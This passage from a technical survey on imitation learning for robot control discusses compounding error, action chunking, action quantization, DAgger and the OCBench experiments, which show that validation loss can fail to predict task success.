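In a simulation of the hard case, cloning with squared error performed very badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing 4 or 8 actions at a time helped further, but sending no commands or random ones eventually beat every learned policy. If the robot may be unstable when left alone, a more complex policy is no longer enough. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such cases in which errors grow as $2^H$ for every method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it returns. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations still prevent this growth, because that guarantee requires only that the expert keep the robot stable.

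*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) studies why committing to several actions at a time helps. In its theoretical setting, the error of a policy that looks only at the current state can grow as $2^H$, while a policy that fits chunks of $k$ actions well has an error bound of order $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, these are about $10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{10}$, so even the smaller bound is too large to be a useful guarantee. A policy that chooses each action from an older state gets the same improvement. The benefit therefore seems to come from relying on states that the latest errors have not yet affected, rather than from planning in chunks.

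The controller that carries out the commands also affects how errors grow. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds a robot's failure probability using the product of its validation loss and an amplification factor that depends on the controller's stiffness and damping. In a simple model, position errors increase with stiffness and decrease with damping. The controller settings with the lowest validation loss can therefore lead to more failures than other settings.

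### Rounding actions to tokens

Many robot policies avoid continuous outputs by rounding each action to one of a finite set of tokens, like those a language model outputs. This makes log loss and the Hellinger distance usable again, but rounding adds error that more data can't remove. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyzes how this error affects return.

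Let $\varepsilon_q$ be the average distance between the expert's action and its rounded version. For a random expert, they bound the loss by order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2 \varepsilon_q.$$

The reward lost to rounding is polynomial in $H$ instead of exponential if deviations die out over time and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. Because the probabilities change gradually, a clone that is slightly off course will usually act as it would have on course.

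The choice of tokens matters more when the expert is deterministic. Rounding actions to equal bins keeps similar actions close together, but rounding them to learned tokens may not. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which learned tokens have a tiny average rounding error on the demonstrations, yet executing the expert's own rounded actions loses a fixed share of the reward. Their example assumes unlimited data, so none of this loss comes from estimation error.

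Cao and Xie also prove a lower bound of order $H(1/n + \varepsilon_q)$ for a broad family of methods with a deterministic expert. If an action ranges from −1 to 1 and is divided into 256 equal bins, rounding changes it by at most 0.004. Over 100 steps, $H\varepsilon_q$ is then 0.4 and $H^2\varepsilon_q$ is 40, out of a possible reward of 100. To close this gap, they also train a model of the environment. The system simulates an episode from the starting state, then executes the simulated actions without observing the real states. This reduces the rounding term to order $H\varepsilon_q$, but only if the environment is stable and the class of models contains the true one.

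### Three regimes

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, sort imitation problems into regimes by which difficulties remain with unlimited data. The table gives the worst-case loss from cloning in each regime, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate of wrong actions that remains on the demonstrations.

| Regime | Expert in the policy class? | Does the expert visit every state the imitator reaches? | Loss from cloning | What can make the loss linear in $H$ |
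|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | none | cloning is enough |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, at least $1/C$ times as often | $\min(CuH\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon H^2)$ | a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | $\varepsilon H^2$ | querying the expert |

For the Goldilocks regime, "Feedback in Imitation Learning" proposes running the clone in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then giving those states more weight in the demonstrations. If recoveries make up 1% of the expert's steps and 20% of the clone's, each recorded recovery counts 20 times. The lost reward is then at most $uH(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in estimating the weights. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the reweighted data, which can be higher than the error on the original data if the clone spends its time in states where the expert is hard to predict. Reweighting helps a limited policy match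 the expert in the states it will reach, but it doesn't help the policy distinguish two states that look the same.

Spencer and colleagues use the same framework to explain why clones copy their previous action. They argue that when the imitator observes everything the expert uses, the cause is limited data or a limited policy class, rather than the causal confusion de Haan and colleagues had proposed. The remaining errors are concentrated where feedback amplifies them. Both groups agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a variable hidden from the imitator influences the expert.

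They also found that many standard benchmarks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 on a simulated walker, compared with the expert's 5,496, and came close to the expert on most other tasks. Success on such benchmarks is weak evidence that cloning will work when the imitator lacks information, because a positive floor moves a problem out of the easy regime.

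### Expert labels on the imitator's own states

DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, is the standard form of interactive imitation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor policy may otherwise spend its time in states that later policies will never enter. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, with unlimited episodes in each round and a suitable loss function, at least one of the policies satisfies

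$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \leq uH\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class achieves on the states collected over $N$ rounds. Ross and colleagues obtain this result by treating each round as a step in an online learning problem, where the average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy.

DAgger fixes the part of the error that comes from missing examples. When a car drifts onto the shoulder, the expert labels the right actions there, and a limited network learns to be accurate where it will actually drive. Foster and colleagues show that DAgger can help even in a task with only two steps. In their example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action easily corrects any mistake, so DAgger needs to learn only the correction instead of the pattern that cloning has to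 learn.

It does not supply missing information. As Gao and colleagues point out, the guarantee depends on the loss achievable in the visited states. Under the wrong-action rate, this is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[1 - \max_a p(a \mid o)\Big],$$

where $o$ is an observation from the collected data and $p(a \mid o)$ is how often the expert recommends action $a$ when the imitator sees $o$. If the expert's answer depends on something the imitator can't see, more answers only make the estimate of $p(a \mid o)$ more precise.

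In the drawer example, the operator answers "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so $\varepsilon_N = 0.5$. With $u = 1$ and a single decision, the first term of the bound is 0.5, which equals the guessing robot's loss. DAgger doesn't help here because the operator never recommends peering, but it does help if the imitator's history already contains the answer, as with the levers whose lights gradually reveal the correct one. Foster and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which one state would reveal everything the learner needs to know but the expert never goes there. Nothing in DAgger leads the learner to that state either, while a learner that explores deliberately solves the task within a few episodes.

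Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding too much information from the imitator can make a benchmark unsolvable even for DAgger, and they suggest using a carefully tuned DAgger as the upper limit for pure imitation. That limit is sensible for copying the expert, but a policy with the same observations can earn a much higher return, as in TunnelVision.

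## When lower imitation loss does not bring better behavior

Held-out loss is measured only in situations the expert reaches, so it can fall while a policy gets worse at its task, or rise while the policy gets better. Robotics teams have reported both, but mostly with policies trained on a few hundred human demonstrations per task, so it is unclear whether more data would solve the problem. Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, to study such cases. A program supplies the demonstrations, so the researchers can generate as many as they need and change one property at a time.

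### A program that demonstrates like a person

OCBench contains 28 tasks for a simulated robot arm, including stacking blocks, locking a drawer, solving the Tower of Hanoi and bowling. The state consists of 28 to 144 numbers, depending on the task. The policy sends seven joint commands 50 times a second.

Older benchmarks with machine-made demonstrations don't reproduce many of the puzzling results seen with human data. On two of these benchmarks, a small network was enough for the best success rate, and policies that chose one action at a time did nearly as well as policies that planned ahead. Park and Levine suspected that human demonstrations differ in three ways: they follow narrow, smooth paths, each action depends on earlier ones, and people solve the same task with different strategies.

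Their program imitates these properties. For each phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, it draws random waypoints and joins them with a smooth curve. It also varies the grasp, speed and strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. Because the program follows a plan it made earlier, the current state does not fully determine its next action. In the loss split, the plan counts as missing information, although recent movements reveal part of it.

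One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps each second, equivalent to more than an hour of robot time. Policies can therefore train on streaming data, with 25,000 new episodes replacing the old ones after every 100,000 training steps. If a policy still fails under these conditions, the cause is not a shortage of demonstrations.

Most of the results below are averages over only two training runs of flow-matching policies. The demonstrations also come from a program, not a person, so the experiments show what human-like data can cause, but not how often real human data causes it.

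### Success can rise along with validation loss

Park and Levine trained policies on fixed datasets of 30,000 episodes for a task with two blocks and 10,000 for a task with a drawer, a window and a block. The validation loss reached a minimum and then kept rising, but the success rate generally did not drop. On both tasks, the final policy succeeded substantially more often than the policy with the lowest validation loss, which the common practice of early stopping would have selected.

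Amiranashvili, Dorka and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft*, had seen the same pattern with demonstrations from human players. Their imitator learned to work toward an iron pickaxe, a goal with 11 subtasks. During training, its test loss (the log loss on unseen recordings) rose while its average return improved. Three training runs had nearly identical losses, but their returns varied over time and followed neither the training loss nor the test loss. The researchers attribute the rising test loss to the diversity of human play.

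Overconfidence may also contribute. A network that overfits gives its preferred actions too much probability, which raises log loss but can also raise the success rate, as in the earlier left-or-right example. Overconfidence can't fully explain the Minecraft results, because always taking the most likely action did considerably worse there than sampling.

The loss used to train flow-matching policies does not measure the error of the executed action, which may explain why lowering it does not always improve behavior. In the robot trials by Allshire and colleagues, action error on unseen demonstrations was the best predictor of success. Training loss was also a significant predictor, but validation loss was not. For one model, validation loss fell and then rose while the robot kept improving.

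Allshire and colleagues warn that action error can't reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails. It can also be compared only between policies that use the same number of steps to turn noise into an action, because using fewer steps lowers the error without improving success. This is probably because fewer steps move the output toward the average action, which minimizes squared error. Training time may account for some of the correlation between action error and success, since later checkpoints tend to have both lower error and higher success. In OCBench, action error tracked success better than the flow loss did, but it leveled off after about 200,000 training steps while success kept rising. Park and Levine therefore conclude that the choice of loss doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

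### When more data does slightly worse

In OCBench, policies trained on 10,000 episodes of a one-block task slightly outperformed policies trained on 50,000. On the drawer-and-window task, policies trained on 10,000 episodes slightly outperformed those trained on 30,000. Both differences were statistically significant across four independently drawn datasets of each size.

Park and Levine cite similar reports from robotics and from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), which lists dataset bias, overfitting and unstable training among the limits of cloned drivers. In those cases, the larger dataset may have contained a different mix of situations. That can't be the reason in OCBench, where both datasets come from the same distribution.

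Limited network capacity doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the effect persisted in models with 540 million parameters. Action error also doesn't fully explain it. Park and Levine still hypothesize that an overfitted policy stays close to the most similar recorded movement, which keeps it out of unfamiliar states. They have only indirect evidence for this and leave the question open.

Another possibility is that the larger dataset needs longer training. Training for the same number of steps repeats each episode of the smaller one-block dataset five times as often as each episode of the larger one. If memorizing movements helps, this repetition gives the policy trained on less data an advantage, and further training on the larger dataset might reverse the result.

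Small datasets are still not desirable in general, as the failures of Cowling's policies with 12 demonstrations show. Copying the nearest recorded movement works only if the dataset contains one that suits the situation.

### The same information on a different scale

Another OCBench experiment changed only the units of the input. One policy received inputs with hand-chosen scales, and another received inputs standardized to the same range. Two more received standardized inputs with the position coordinates multiplied by 0.1 or 10. All four trained on streaming data for the two-block task and a one-disk Tower of Hanoi.

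The policies' training and validation errors were almost indistinguishable, but their success rates differed substantially. Multiplying an input by a constant doesn't change the information it carries, and the network's first layer could undo the scaling. The error floor is therefore identical, and the class error should be nearly identical. But the scaling changes which solution training finds. A policy that relies on the disk's position and one that relies on the arm's joint angles might predict the demonstrations equally well but respond differently after the arm has drifted.

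To test this idea, Park and Levine measured the error in states that the policies themselves had reached. In each such state of the Tower of Hanoi task, the demonstrating program made a new plan, and they compared its action with the policy's using squared error. This error, $L_{\text{own}}$, differed between the policies and tracked success better than training or validation error did. In a preliminary comparison of policies that received camera images with policies that received the state, $L_{\text{own}}$ and validation error ranked the two kinds of policy in opposite orders, and the ranking by $L_{\text{own}}$ better matched their success.

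This is the only explanation in the study that Park and Levine say they are relatively confident in. The measurement is imperfect because the program that generates the demonstrations picks its plans at random, so a policy that takes another valid route also gets a high error. Streaming data does not remove the problem because new demonstrations come from the same program and may not include the states that only the imitator reaches.

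### Larger networks

On two basic OCBench tasks, success kept improving as networks grew to about 500 million parameters, compared with about 0.5 million in a typical network for older synthetic benchmarks. This happened even though the policy received the state directly instead of images. Amiranashvili and colleagues also found that larger cloned policies played Minecraft better, with average return rising from 27.9 for their smallest network to 53.4 for their largest.

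Flow matching may need large networks because its training target is noisy. Park and Levine tested this by compressing each sequence of 25 actions into four discrete tokens and training a network to predict the tokens one by one. Small networks did better with tokens than with flow matching, but larger networks still did better than small ones when predicting tokens, so flow matching is at most part of the reason that size helps. The other hypothesis, that human-like behavior is complex, remains plausible but untested. The experiment also doesn't show whether a larger network helps because it represents the expert better, trains more easily or memorizes more.

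### Reward that jumps between checkpoints

A trained policy's return can also depend on exactly when training stopped. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert controlling simulated walking robots, under conditions chosen to make cloning easy. The expert and the physics were deterministic and the policy class included the expert's kind of network, so the error floor was zero. The dataset held 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

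The imitation loss decreased smoothly during training, but the return swung sharply, sometimes between one update and the next. The swings persisted even when every update used fresh demonstrations. When the researchers moved a good policy's parameters slightly in two directions taken from its training updates, the loss barely changed, but the return varied erratically between nearby parameter settings.

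They trace the swings to the randomness in each update, which comes from estimating the gradient on a small batch of data. This slightly changes the policy's actions, and the feedback between policy and robot amplifies the change over hundreds of steps. Larger networks and standard regularization did not help. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate did, but slowed training. A cheaper remedy is to deploy a running average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters $\theta$, updated after each training step by

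$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \beta\bar\theta + (1-\beta)\theta,$$

with $\beta$ slightly below 1. It greatly reduced the swings across tasks and architectures.

Block and colleagues also gave their imitators the previous action as an input, which may have strengthened the feedback. Even so, anyone who compares methods using one checkpoint each can easily mistake such a swing for an improvement.

### Why action chunking helps

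Most current robot policies use action chunking, in which they predict several actions from one observation and execute some or all of them before the next observation. In OCBench, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on the one-block and one-disk tasks, even with streaming data. Policies that executed 25 actions at a time (half a second of movement) did well. This is puzzling because a policy that gets observations more often has more information and can correct its errors sooner.

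One explanation is that human demonstrators are non-Markovian, meaning that their actions depend on more than the current state. Suppose an operator always touches a drawer handle, pauses for 10 steps while the image stays the same, and then pulls. Of the 11 decisions made on that image, 10 are to wait. If a policy chooses one action at a time from the current image alone, it will wait forever if it always takes the most likely action, and for a random time if it samples. A policy that predicts 15 actions at once can learn the whole pause and the pull.

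*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* reports such a pause in human recordings of a drawer task. During the pause, the single-action policy had a much higher prediction error than a policy acting on an older image. Across 90 tasks, the researchers could predict the human's action better from the image 10 steps earlier than from the current one. If people reacted only to the current state, and the current image showed all of it, an older image could not contain more information about the action. Human reaction time is a likely cause, since 10 steps is half a second in these recordings.

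Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the explanation by changing the expert. All their policies received two frames and predicted 15 actions, but executed between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. With human demonstrations, success on four simulated tasks was highest when the policy executed an intermediate number of actions. With a Markovian expert, success was highest at one action and generally fell as the number grew. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated alignment movements to the Markovian expert's program for a furniture-assembly task, an intermediate number was best again.

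### Chunks, delays and ensembles

As the previous section mentioned, acting on older observations in theory limits compounding error as much as chunking does. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* also tests these delayed policies in practice, choosing a new action at every step from an observation several steps old. The table shows each method's success rate in percent at its best chunk length or delay.

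| Task | One action | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay | Chunks, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better. The delayed policy decides at every step, so the benefit there does not come from making fewer decisions. On the other three tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of chunking's gain, while a delay drawn at random at each step came close to chunking. The researchers attribute this to a chunking policy learning to predict each action from many different delays, which makes it behave like an ensemble of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Combining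 several separately trained networks improved results further, especially on Transport.

They also measured how non-Markovian each Libero task's demonstrations were, using the improvement in prediction from adding a delay. That improvement had little correlation with how much chunking raised success on the task, so the demonstrators' dependence on the past cannot be the only reason chunking helps.

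In OCBench, a randomly delayed policy also performed well, but it did not match chunking. Control frequency may explain why this result differs from that of the delay experiments, which used 15 to 20 steps a second, while OCBench runs at 50. When the same researchers tried 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies matched chunking only when they treated five successive actions as one. At such rates, a person's movement over several steps probably comes from a single decision.

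### Chunks that stop errors from growing

The other main explanation is that chunking limits compounding error, and it applies even if the expert is Markovian and the policy sees the full state. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, consider robots for which deviations die out while a fixed sequence of commands runs. Low-level controllers that hold a commanded position often have this effect. A cloned policy can destroy this stability by reacting wrongly to each deviation it sees.

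In a simplified version, every look at the state multiplies the deviation by 2, because the policy corrects badly, and every step of movement multiplies it by 0.9. With one look per step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. With a look only every $\ell$ steps, it changes by a factor of $2 \times 0.9^{\ell}$ per chunk, which is below 1 if

$$\ell > \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 6.6.$$

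Seven actions per chunk are therefore enough. Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, where the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with how strongly the policy can react. With long enough chunks, the error over an episode of any length is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations. The policy must *execute* the chunk, because predicting several actions and using only the first doesn't give this guarantee.

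Chunking is not enough if deviations grow while commands run without feedback. In that case, the researchers recommend disturbing the expert's movements during part of data collection and recording the action the expert intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert corrects small errors.

### How much each explanation accounts for

Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error directly in the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian expert, policies did best when they executed four actions at a time, as the stability argument would predict, but with 200 or more they did best executing one. The team also ran three rounds in which the expert took over from failing policies and demonstrated the correction. For the non-Markovian expert, this left the best number of actions to execute at a time roughly unchanged. Policies still repeated alignment movements without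 moving on to the grasp, because the corrections contained the same hidden plans.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that non-Markovian experts matter more than compounding error in their setting, at least with moderate amounts of data. This conflicts with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which longer action chunks helped on the Tool Hang task even though the expert was Markovian and the policy saw the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small dataset inflated compounding error, or that keeping only the expert's successful episodes made the data non-Markovian. The expert succeeds only about 70% of the time, so each recorded success depends partly on luck.

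Park and Levine's version of the test suggests that both causes contribute. When they made their program draw a new random plan at every step, which removes the dependence on earlier plans, the gap between single actions and chunks shrank but did not close. A perfect single-action copy of such a demonstrator would succeed as often as the demonstrator, so the remaining gap probably comes from small fitting errors that build up.

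### History in place of chunks

In OCBench, policies that received the last 25 states had lower flow loss and lower action error than policies that received only the current state, yet the added history could reduce their success. It should have helped if single-action policies fail because they can't see the expert's plan. The policies were trained on streaming data, so overfitting to a small dataset doesn't explain the result. Park and Levine leave two explanations open. The policy may copy the previous action, or a larger input may differ from the training data in more ways.

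Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result. With 1,000 demonstrations from their non-Markovian program, policies with 12 to 20 frames of history that executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best two-frame policy executed six and succeeded 90.6% of the time. With 200 demonstrations, long-history policies still did poorly when they looked that often. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, going from two frames to eight also improved success and shifted the best number of executed actions from eight to two. (Each of these real-robot success rates comes from only 20 trials.)

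The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. The policies of Zeng and colleagues always learned to predict 15 actions, even when they executed only one, and copying the last action is a poor way to predict that far ahead. On most tasks, these policies also used separate image encoders for recent and older frames, and training randomly hid the features of the recent frames so that the network could not ignore the older ones. Neither study isolates which of these choices makes history useful.

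### When loss does predict return

In the NetHack and Atari experiments of Tuyls and colleagues, clones with lower loss usually earned higher returns. The clones differed mainly in network size and training compute, and shared the same inputs, data and type of loss. The researchers also used the lowest held-out loss at each level of compute, which excludes policies trained past that minimum. Each OCBench comparison breaks one of these conditions, by rescaling the inputs, adding history or continuing to train after validation loss starts to rise.

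The task may also affect how well loss predicts performance. A game score adds up over many decisions, so a slightly better policy usually scores slightly more, whereas one bad grasp can fail a whole manipulation task. But Minecraft is also a game with a score and discrete actions, and loss predicted performance poorly there. One difference is that the Minecraft clones learned from many people with different habits, while each NetHack or Atari clone copied a single artificial player. Loss therefore seems most reliable for ranking policies that differ only in how well they fit the same consistent expert.

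### Tests for the source of an error

The tests in the table below change one thing at a time and compare both loss and success. The loss should be log loss or action error, computed the same way for every policy. Measuring success reliably takes several training runs, averaged parameters and enough trials. When success rates are near 50%, a difference between policies must be about 20 percentage points to distinguish it from chance with 50 trials per policy, or about 6 points with 500.

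Repeated labels give a direct estimate of expert noise. If the expert gives two independent answers $a$ and $a'$ in the same full state, half the average squared difference equals the noise variance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(A \mid S).$$

If we repeatedly sample the demonstrator's action at the same imitator observation, while the hidden part of the state varies as it does in the demonstrations, we can estimate the combined error from noise and missing information. Under squared error, subtracting the estimate for noise alone gives the error from missing information.

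Corrections collected from a failing policy can also be misleading training data. Allshire and colleagues had a box-folding policy that succeeded 24% of the time and mainly lacked small adjustments, so operators took over whenever it had trouble. Training on these interventions alone worked worse than mixing them with earlier data. The original data was recorded inside a cage and the interventions outside it, an irrelevant difference that the policy could use to tell the two datasets apart.

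| Test | Result and likely source | What can confound it |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations from the same expert | Held-out error falls and success rises: too little data. Error levels off well above zero: noise, missing information or a limited policy class | The larger dataset may need longer training; new operators change the noise |
| Larger network with the same inputs and outputs | Held-out error falls and success rises: the smaller network was too limited or hard to train | The larger network may also memorize more; success may already be at its limit |
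| Longer history | Error falls and success rises: the current observation lacked information. Error falls and success drops: copying or unfamiliar histories | More inputs need more data; architecture and the number of predicted actions affect the result |
| The expert's own inputs | Held-out log loss falls: the imitator lacked information | The new inputs may be easier to learn from, even if they add no information |
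| Repeated expert labels on the same observation | Answers differ in the same full state: expert noise. They differ only when the hidden state does: missing information | The expert may remember earlier answers or act differently when labeling; a consistent bias stays invisible |
| Error on the imitator's own states | Much higher than held-out error: distribution shift | Other valid routes count as errors; the expert may be unreliable in strange states; long stalls can dominate the average |
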